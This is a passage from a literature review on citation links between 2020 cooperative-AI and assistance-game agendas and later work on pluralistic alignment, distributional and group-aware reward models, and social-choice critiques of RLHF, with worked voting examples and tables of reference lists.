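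Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, work on that step. Their team includes Zhi-Xuan and Yejin Choi, a co-author of the roadmap. They propose one measure of the ideal agreement, Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x).$$

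If one arrangement gives two people gains of 6 and 1 and another gives them 3 and 3, the sum is higher for the first (7 against 6) and the product is higher for the second (9 against 6). The product also avoids having to compare the units of different people's gains, because measuring one person's gains in units ten times smaller multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. A system would rarely compute the ideal exactly. It would choose between methods that take little computation, such as following an established rule, and methods that take more, such as simulating a negotiation, depending on whether the better result justifies the extra computation. But it still needs an estimate of what each person gains, so preferences become an input again. Nash's solution dates from around 1950, so its use is not evidence that a paper drew on the 2020 documents.

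### Two papers from 2026

Of the papers here that cite none of the 2020 documents, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the vocabulary closest to theirs. LaCroix describes alignment as a problem of delegation from human principals to an artificial agent. Alignment can fail because the system pursues a flawed stand-in for the real goal, because people can't see or check what it does, or because the principals want different things. In predictive policing, for instance, developers use past arrests as a stand-in for crime. The system then sends more police to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed, whose residents have the least power to correct it.

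LaCroix also discusses the single-human version of assistance games. The 75 references include none of the 2020 documents, but they do include related work: the doctoral thesis of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote both multi-principal papers; a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell; and a paper from the NeurIPS 2020 workshop on Cooperative AI. The word "principal" comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which LaCroix traces to work from the 1970s and 1980s. A paper's use of "principal" or "delegation" is therefore poor evidence that it drew on ARCHES, unless it also uses a more specific term such as "multi/single".

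LaCroix objects to philosophers who ground alignment in a fair procedure. People can agree on the procedure, LaCroix argues, and still end up with a system that pursues a flawed goal or that they cannot inspect. This objection also applies to negotiated norms.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, start from the roadmap's three kinds of pluralism and argue that they are incomplete, because a model could match a population's opinions overall while agreeing with each user in turn, so that nobody meets a different view. They want models to admit that a view is partial, point out disagreement, and change position only for a reason. They tested two models by stating an opinion and then pressing the model to agree. In one case the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then demands that the model stop presenting both sides. On their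 combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.34 on disputed facts and 0.14 on personal relationships. They wrote all 198 prompts themselves, and both models have since been superseded, so the results are more an illustration than a measurement.

The reference list has 20 entries. Five are works of philosophy, the latest from 1996, and the other 15 date from 2022 or later, so the list includes none of the 2020 agendas.

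The table has a row only for papers with a search of the whole reference list behind them.

| Paper | Year | Type | References | 2020 document cited | Passing or substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | 2024 | Definitions and a test of models | about 135 | none | – |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 2024 | Philosophical argument | over 300 | ARCHES | substantive |
| | | | | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | substantive |
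| | | | | July assistance game paper | substantive, but borderline |
| LaCroix | 2026 | Philosophical argument | 75 | none | – |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | 2026 | Conceptual argument with a small test | 20 | none | – |

The citations of ARCHES and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* count as substantive because the need for incentives to cooperate is a premise of the contractualist proposal. The citation of the July paper is harder to classify. The paper represents the position being criticized, but the criticism concerns Harsanyi's theorem and RLHF, not misreporting. A stricter reader could fairly call this a passing citation.

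### Does the type of paper matter?

It would make sense if philosophical papers cited the 2020 documents and engineering papers did not. ARCHES and the cooperative AI agenda offer concepts and research directions, which help someone arguing about what alignment should mean, but an engineer needs a definition precise enough to measure and a dataset to measure it on.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) steer a model toward the values of a country or political group by giving it sample questions with answers. The model chooses the set of answers that best predict one another, so nobody has to label them. With Llama 3.1 70B, this method predicted a country's most common answer on GlobalOpinionQA 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent when the samples used the real survey answers. Nothing in ARCHES would have helped them run this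 experiment. They take their definition of success, steerability, from Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap. They also cite the roadmap when they explain why a single set of values won't do, along with a 2020 article by the philosopher Iason Gabriel and a 2024 paper on social choice.

The table gives this idea little support. LaCroix's paper is as philosophical as the one by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and the paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues is also mostly argument. Only one of the four papers in the table cites the 2020 documents. It is one of these three argumentative papers, but chance alone would put it in that group three times out of four. The four papers are not a random sample, and the two from 2026 are too recent to have been chosen for their prominence. Even in a random sample, one citing paper in four would be compatible with a true citation rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about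 80 percent.

There are at least two rival explanations for the one positive case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite more than 300 works, over twice as many as any other paper in the table, and a list that long is more likely to include any given work. Their coauthor Micah Carroll also worked at Berkeley, where the assistance game papers were written, and had already published with Russell and Hadfield-Menell.

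The three empty rows don't establish that the 2020 documents had no influence on those papers. If all three had drawn on ARCHES, the MacRobertses' 30 percent figure implies about a one-in-three chance that none would cite it ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). For the roadmap, the documented origin of its jury is better evidence of independence.

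## Do papers on distributional and group-aware reward models cite them?

RLHF's reward model turns many people's choices into one score, so an engineer who wants to keep disagreement visible would naturally start there. The table below covers four papers that take this approach. Only the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues cites a 2020 document, the July assistance game paper by Fickinger and colleagues, and only in passing. But the other three maximise the kind of objective set out in that July paper, so their methods could in principle have come from it.

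### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice between two answers but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the person's identity, since developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. The term also covers lapses of judgment and the instructions the person was following.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about a grant they can't get, while each low-income student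 gains 10. Mentioning the grant then adds $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$ units per user on average, but loses 80 percent of the comparisons.

The general result concerns the Borda count. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer $a$ to $b$, then

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where an answer counts as beating itself half the time. Suppose developers fit a standard reward model to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The theorem is that the model gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$.

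The proof mostly comes down to one equation. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any answer's score no longer improves the fit, which requires that

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for $a$ against every other answer, and the right side adds up the actual win rates for $a$. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

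This ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value answer B at 3, and the other 10 percent, who all value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values answer C at 2. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

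No algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons, because they record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, B is better on average. If B is worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, A is better on average. People make the same choices in both cases. The Borda count and the average rank answers the same way when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, so the problem arises when people disagree about some answers more than others.

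### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores. In their mean-and-variance version, the network outputs an average $\mu(a)$ and a spread $\sigma(a)$ for each answer, and treats the score as a draw from the corresponding bell curve. When a person prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

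where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The fraction inside is large when the averages are far apart relative to the spreads. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model expects 92 percent of people to prefer $a$. With spreads of 2 it expects 64 percent. A second version, the categorical one, divides the probability among ten fixed scores instead. In either version the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

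They tested the idea in 2023 on an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The hidden context was which standard people had used. A reward model could guess the standard because the requests in the two halves were very different, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model scored 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 on the mixture, so explained variance is only meaningful when compared with other results from the same version of the model.

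The other test used 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 percent of cases. The researchers then ranked answers by a low quantile, the score that an answer would exceed in 99 draws out of 100. An answer with an average of 3 and a spread of 2 gets about −1.7, while one with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5 gets about 0.8. With the categorical model, this cut the harmful share to 13.4 percent but lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by two percentage points. When the same model ranked answers by their average, the harmful share was 32.1 percent, worse than the standard model's, so the improvement came from avoiding answers with a wide spread. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. The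 disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is indirect evidence about a divided public.

Siththaranjan and colleagues mention the July paper in passing, for mechanism design, in a sentence about earlier work that "associated preference or reward learning with concepts in economics". They credit it with linking the two subjects, not with the idea of a system that maximises a combination of several principals' rewards. In the same section, they still write that to their knowledge nobody had specifically analysed preference learning with hidden context before. For the Borda theorem, the related earlier work they name is a 2014 paper by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal on ranking from pairwise data.

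### Separate reward models for separate groups

A spread shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who wants what. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to identify groups of people with similar preferences. They start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the model to raise that group's reward.

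They also prove what they call an impossibility result, which gives a lower bound on the gap between the language model that pooled RLHF produces and the one that would suit a given group best. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. But if two groups have different ideal models, any single model, including one trained by max-min, must fall short for at least one of them. The theorem is therefore a reason to switch to max-min only if max-min divides the shortfall between groups better, which needs to be tested by experiment.

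In their small experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and 80 percent of the simulated feedback favoured positive sentiment while 20 percent favoured brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6 percent of the time and the minority's 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. After RLHF with that reward model, the minority preferred the new answers to the original model's 45 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent after max-min training. The majority also did slightly better with max-min training (57.5 against 55.1 percent), though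 in another pair of groups, at a six-to-one ratio, the majority did slightly worse.

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume that developers know which party each comparison came from. In their example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. If the developers estimate each party's rewards separately, they can choose B by maximising either the lowest reward or the product of the rewards. Maximising the average would not single out B, because all three options average ½.

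A single party may supply too few comparisons to estimate its rewards well. The researchers therefore assume that all parties care about the same small set of features and differ only in how they weight them, so everyone's data helps to find the features. They judge each candidate policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, and prove bounds on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. In a simulation with 24 artificial parties, a pooled reward model stayed well short of the best policy even with thousands of comparisons per party.

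The product rule's choice depends on where the zero point of the rewards is set, but comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, a problem Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, the rule picks rewards of 3 and 3 over rewards of 6 and 1. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, but the unequal pair then wins by 176 to 169. Max-min training has a similar problem, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off.

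They also address cyclic preferences, like those of the three voters who rank A, B and C in rotation, by looking for a lottery over answers that does at least as well as any alternative on average. For the three voters, the lottery picks each option a third of the time.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, offer developers a choice between separate reward models for each person or cluster and one combined reward. Their rule for combining rewards is

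$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right),$$

which becomes the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. For the two sets of juror scores compared earlier (9, 9, 1 and 6, 6, 5), the average favours the first, but at $\alpha = -1$ the second wins by about 5.5 to 2.1. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes this ranking, so the rule avoids the zero-point problem in its simplest form, though a constant added to just one person's reward can still matter. They also design charges that make honest feedback each person's best choice.

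Their experiment used the five people who had contributed the most comparisons to a dataset of text summaries, which is a narrow sample of human disagreement. The training data included 5,373 comparisons from each person. With an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, both the personal and the clustered reward models predicted these people's choices significantly better than a single model did. This result required retraining part of the language model, and retraining only the final layer worked less well.

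### An ensemble without names

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use neither identities nor groups. They train a small set of reward models and weight them so that the share of the weight favoring one answer over another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, reward models with 70 percent of the weight should prefer it too. Each reward model is then used to produce a separate language model. Developers can show users the answers from all the language models, let users pick a model, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism in the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues.

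Finding a perfectly matching collection is computationally intractable (assuming P ≠ NP), even for a single prompt and with the true shares known. But an approximate match needs few reward models, for much the same reason that an opinion poll needs few respondents. If developers could copy the preferences of $k$ people drawn at random, the average squared error for any pair of answers would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people, that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In practice, people's full preferences are unknown, so the researchers add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. Their collections matched people's choices better than the best possible single reward model could.

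They also prove that developers can drop reward models with extreme views with little loss, but this guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. For a squared error of 0.01, under one setting of the theorem, a reward model counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with people exceeds three times the best possible rate plus 40 percentage points. If the best possible rate is 20 percent, the threshold is 100 percent and no reward model can exceed it.

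### What the reference lists contain

The table leaves out Halpern and colleagues, because it again covers only papers with a full search of the reference list.

| Paper | Year | Type | References | 2020 document cited | Passing or substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | 2023 | Theorem, reward model and experiments | just over 50 | July assistance game paper | passing |
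| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2024 | Theorem, training method and experiments | about 40 | none | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2024, revised 2026 | Theory with simulations | about 60 | none | – |
| Park and colleagues | 2024 | Theory with experiments | about 80 | none | – |

A surname search of Park and colleagues' reference list finds Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both assistance game papers, only for a 2021 paper on learning from fixed datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* as a source on RLHF.

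*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Zhong and colleagues, appeared in March 2024 with five authors and now has a new title and a sixth author. The current version cites an article from 2026, so the team has had two years to add references. In a passage on the paper's place in history, they name contemporary papers from 2024 and later work that built on theirs, and they describe their paper as among the first theoretical treatments of multi-party RLHF. A reader would most expect to find the July paper cited there. But the team wrote the passage to establish priority, which gives them a reason to define the topic narrowly, and a robot that learns from demonstrations is not RLHF in the usual sense.

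Zhong and colleagues do cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who cite the July paper. They cite that work for the points that differences in feedback may reflect real disagreement and that preferences vary systematically between people. Neither point is particular to the assistance game papers, so this indirect link doesn't show that those papers influenced Zhong and colleagues.

Chakraborty and colleagues and Park and colleagues also do not cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, although that paper was only months old and dealt with the same problem. Because their reference lists are this incomplete, the absence of a 2020 workshop paper about robots is little evidence that nobody on the teams had read it. However, these three papers first appeared between February and April 2024, and Park and colleagues describe the other two as independent work. The teams probably had little chance to copy each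 other's references, so their omissions are closer to separate observations.

### Could the assistance game have led to these methods?

In a multi-principal assistance game, the system has to infer each person's reward function $R_i$ and maximise a combination $W(R_1,\dots,R_N)$. It takes four changes to turn this into RLHF with several parties:

1. Let each person's only move be to pick the better of two answers.
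2. Assume that people pick according to the usual formula, so that they choose the answer they value more often but not always.
3. Assume that they answer honestly.
4. End the game once the comparisons are in, and let the system choose a policy.

The remaining steps are to estimate each $R_i$ from comparisons and then maximise $W$. Zhong and colleagues solve this problem when $W$ is the average, the minimum or the geometric mean. Max-min training is the case where $W$ is the minimum and groups replace individuals. The combined reward of Park and colleagues is another choice of $W$.

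So all three methods could have come from the July paper, but the derivation removes nearly everything that distinguished it, including the shared world where people act and a dishonest demonstration leaves them worse off in some way. The remaining part is a welfare function applied to estimated rewards, which anyone could take from a social choice textbook. Chakraborty and colleagues credit their rule to Amartya Sen, and the other two teams cite Hervé Moulin's 2004 textbook for theirs.

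Zhong and colleagues present their main bound on estimation error as a generalisation of one in a 2023 paper by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, which analysed RLHF with a single reward function. Park and colleagues build one of their lower bounds on the same paper. Even the charges for dishonest feedback, the part of their work closest to the assistance game papers, come from auction theory of the 1960s and 1970s, with each person paying for the loss that their report causes the others. The December paper's collegial mechanism doesn't require anyone to collect payments, because people who give dishonest feedback lose some of their own reward.

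The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues is harder to derive from an assistance game. In an assistance game, each human is a player with a separate reward function, whereas the paper's theorem describes what happens when the learner cannot tell people apart. The low quantile they use does resemble an egalitarian choice of $W$. If the hidden context is the person's identity, ranking answers by the bottom 1 percent of scores means judging each answer by the people who like it least. But they present the quantile as a form of risk aversion and don't connect it to fairness between people.

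Halpern and colleagues' approach is the furthest from the 2020 agendas. They never combine rewards into one objective, and they point to earlier proofs that infinitely many different populations could produce the same shares of choices. If half of all people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, for instance, the A supporters may all be C supporters or may all be D supporters. In an assistance game, the system has to infer each person's reward function, which is impossible with the data that Halpern and colleagues use.

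## Do social-choice critiques of RLHF cite them?

The researchers who built those reward models used a welfare function from social choice theory. Other researchers have used the theory to ask whether RLHF combines people's preferences in a defensible way. This question is close to the one the four 2020 documents address, and two of these researchers' papers have a co-author who helped write one of those documents. None of the six papers in the table below cites any of the four.

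### Two impossibility theorems

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He asked for four things:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, whatever they think of C.
- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- No one person's preferences always settle the group ranking.

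With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle, which violates the third condition. The Borda count, which ordinary reward models follow, violates the second.

Amartya Sen proved a related result about personal freedom in 1970. He showed that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls.

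His illustration has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. Prude has the right to choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He would choose nobody, which rules out Prude as the reader. Lewd has the right to choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He would choose to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, which rules out Lewd as the reader, so no option is left.

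### Does either theorem make alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF. In his model, several annotators rank a language model's possible outputs and some rule combines their rankings. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every annotator equally. He infers from Sen's theorem that a democratic process can't protect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and so that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

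The theorems are correct, but neither conclusion follows from them. Many rules, including the Borda count, treat annotators equally, and each gives up one of Arrow's other conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual solution is to relax the second condition. So developers have many rules to choose from but no neutral way to choose.

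Both theorems show only that every rule goes wrong for some set of preferences, which may not be the set real annotators have. Mishra's abstract contains a stronger claim, that aligning a model with everyone will always violate somebody's private preferences.

Mishra's own example doesn't support this. Annotator A ranks a model's possible statements about a political party, from best to worst, as neutral, "fascist", "not fascist". Annotator B ranks them "not fascist", neutral, "fascist". Mishra gives B the right to choose between "not fascist" and neutral, and concludes that the result is inconsistent. But the order "not fascist", neutral, "fascist" respects both B's right and the annotators' shared preference for neutral over "fascist". Sen's paradox would arise only if both annotators preferred "fascist" to "not fascist", and B doesn't.

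Sen's theorem also assumes one outcome for everybody. Prude and Lewd clash because each cares about what the other reads. If users care only about their own conversations, a chatbot can give each of them a different answer, as a steerable model does. Mishra mentions a student who does not want to see language they consider racist. A classroom assistant could learn this about one student without holding a vote. The theorem matters more for answers that affect other people, or for default behaviour that every user gets, but nobody needs it to see that two people who want incompatible things from a shared decision can't both get them.

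Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, similarly call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is untenable, because which of the theorem's conditions are worth having depends on the decision.

Mishra's practical advice still holds. He recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model at release, because different rules can pick different outputs from the same rankings. Suppose 30 percent of annotators rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if the developers count only first places. If they instead drop output 3, which has the fewest first places, and pass its votes to those annotators' second choice, output 1 wins by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text swaps these two results.) Two companies could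 therefore hire the same annotators and end up with differently aligned models.

### Was the argument new in 2023?

Mishra writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had formally investigated these arguments for RLHF. He credits the philosopher Iason Gabriel with touching on them in 2020, and cites none of the four 2020 documents.

Taken literally, the claim is consistent with the 2020 documents. The July assistance game paper used Gibbard's theorems on misreporting, not Arrow's or Sen's, and its robot learns from what people do in a shared world, not from their comparisons of text. Dafoe and colleagues summarised Arrow's theorem, but as background to a discussion of institutions. However, a reader could easily take Mishra to mean that nobody had applied impossibility theorems to AI alignment, which would be wrong, because the July paper had done so for a system with several principals. Mahendra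 Prasad had also published a chapter called "Social choice and the value alignment problem" in 2018.

The closest precedent came from voting theory. In 2020 Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia studied which voting conditions hold when researchers fit a statistical model to pairwise comparisons, as developers do in RLHF. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that the standard model respects unanimous preferences but can contradict consistent majorities. Mishra cites a 2018 paper by Noothigattu, Procaccia and others on automated ethical decisions, but not the 2020 one, which is a stronger candidate for a missing citation than the July assistance game paper. His list has only 27 entries, so the July paper's absence is weak evidence about whether he knew it.

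### A voting step inside RLHF

Conitzer and his 11 co-authors, who include voting theorists, philosophers and machine learning researchers, start from the choices that Arrow's theorem leaves open. In their example, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and elects B.

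They want developers to choose such a rule openly, and call the result reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In one version, several annotators rank the same answers and a voting rule merges their rankings before anyone trains the reward model. In another, the reward model $\psi$ also receives a description $f_i$ of the annotator, so that it predicts how a particular kind of person would rate an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers then generate $N$ descriptions that together represent everyone the system affects, and combine the predicted ratings with a welfare function $W$:

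$$W(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)).$$

They also suggest replacing reinforcement learning with a simulated vote. The simulated people would choose a winning answer for each prompt, and the language model would learn to imitate the winners. Alternatively, the vote could take place whenever a user asks something, with no further training. The vote could also select three answers for the model to present as a list.

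Parts of this resemble the 2020 documents. The formula is the combined reward of an assistance game, with ratings in place of reward functions. The simulated vote is similar to Direction 22 of ARCHES, in which a system predicts what a committee would decide. But Conitzer and colleagues compare their simulated decisions to two language model papers from 2022 and 2023, and their roughly 110 references include none of the four documents.

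The omission is odd because Stuart Russell co-wrote this paper and both papers on assistance games with many humans. The reference list does include a 2020 paper on assistance games with one human, which Russell and Rachel Freedman wrote with others for the NeurIPS workshop on Cooperative AI. Conitzer and colleagues cite it in a background sentence as one of several approaches to value alignment.

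They also cite *Cooperative AI*, the 2021 comment in *Nature* by Dafoe and others, when they discuss whether people who disagree should have separate AI systems. They compare this to a group splitting up to eat at different restaurants, and suggest that research on cooperative AI could help if the separate systems come into conflict. The citation is brief, but it shows that the team had heard of the field, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain why they don't cite the agenda. Conitzer works at a laboratory called Foundations of Cooperative AI. The team associated the field with conflict between AI systems, which is also how Dafoe and colleagues had presented it, and looked elsewhere for ideas about one system with many principals.

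In the same passage, Conitzer and colleagues write that it might be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals. The multiplicity thesis in ARCHES implies that several systems are hard to avoid, so a team working from ARCHES would probably have answered that thesis or at least mentioned it.

### Which voting standards does RLHF fail?

Dai and Fleisig mainly list reasons why results about elections don't transfer directly to RLHF. An election has a fixed set of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite several voting conditions to cover unseen answers and the population from which the annotators are sampled.

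One of these definitions is meant to generalise the principle that an option which beats every other in a majority vote should win. It fails to do so because it compares answers by the average strength of people's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A by one unit and 40 percent prefer B by four, the average favours B by one unit, even though the majority prefers A.

Ge and colleagues use a simpler model they call linear social choice. Each answer has a list of numerical features, and a person's score for it is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. The reward model must score answers the same way, using a single set of weights. Developers often build reward models similarly, by training one final layer on top of an existing language model.

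Ge and colleagues test two conditions. Pareto optimality, Arrow's first condition, requires the reward model to follow unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. The paper proves that standard training can fail both, as can any method that minimises a loss function of the same broad type.

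An example adapted from their proof describes each answer by two features. Answer A is at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). A and B each have a near-copy that is 0.01 lower on the first feature, and C has a near-copy, C′, at (−0.01, 0.005). Sixty percent of people have weights (1, 4) and the rest have (−1, 0). Everyone prefers C′ to C, because both groups score C′ at 0.01 and C at 0. But standard training on all their comparisons gives weights of roughly (0.27, 0.01), so C′ scores about −0.003 and ranks below C. The fit depends mostly on the big differences among A, B and C, so the tiny difference between C and C′ barely affects it, even though everyone agrees about it.

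The failure comes from using one set of weights to score all answers. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model free to score each answer independently would respect unanimity, because it would follow the Borda count. They also report that later researchers showed that the failure extends beyond linear models.

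Ge and colleagues fix the problem with a rule based on the Copeland score, the number of other answers that an answer beats in a majority vote. The rule allows only weights that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that at least one allowed set of weights can rank first, then fills each later place the same way. The rule meets both conditions and can be computed efficiently. Ge and colleagues present it as theory and did not train a language model with it.

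Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to B, and the developers add a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, B now gets 140 points and A gets 120. Voting theorists want rules whose results don't change when such "clones" are added, and Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count badly fails this test. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so this is probably a more common problem than violated unanimity. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it still requires a definition of "close".

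### Letting chance decide

Arrow's theorem is about rules that return a definite ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should follow a rule that returns probabilities. Like the lottery that Zhong and colleagues use for cyclic preferences, a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the options that no other set can beat on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats all the others, it gets probability 1. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about how people rank lotteries, the maximal lottery rule is the only one that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions and treats everyone equally.

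To test the idea, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of favourite colours. Two people in five ranked red first, then green, then blue. The other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. The model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, but switched to blue when the researchers removed green. A model trained toward the maximal lottery answered blue in both cases. With cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but with only three possible answers it gives little evidence about open-ended conversation.

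Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, excludes this escape by assumption. He studies rules that use only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues, and proves that a version of Arrow's theorem still holds. He requires that, when the population is not evenly split between two outcomes, the rule settle on one order of them as the sample grows. When majority preferences form a cycle, a maximal lottery violates this condition, because it keeps choosing at random even though every pair has a clear majority. The two results are compatible, and the choice between them depends on whether it is a fault for a chatbot to give different answers to the same question.

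Developers may also have stopped using the Borda count without saying so. According to the survey, many reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before training the reward model. In an idealised case this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, under which blue would have won. If such a small step in data preparation can change the winner, Mishra's case for publishing the voting rule is stronger.

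### The six reference lists

| Paper | Year | Type | References | 2020 document cited | Passing or substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | 2023 | Known theorems applied to RLHF | 27 | none | – |
| Conitzer and colleagues | 2024 | Position paper | about 110 | none (cites the 2021 *Nature* comment) | – |
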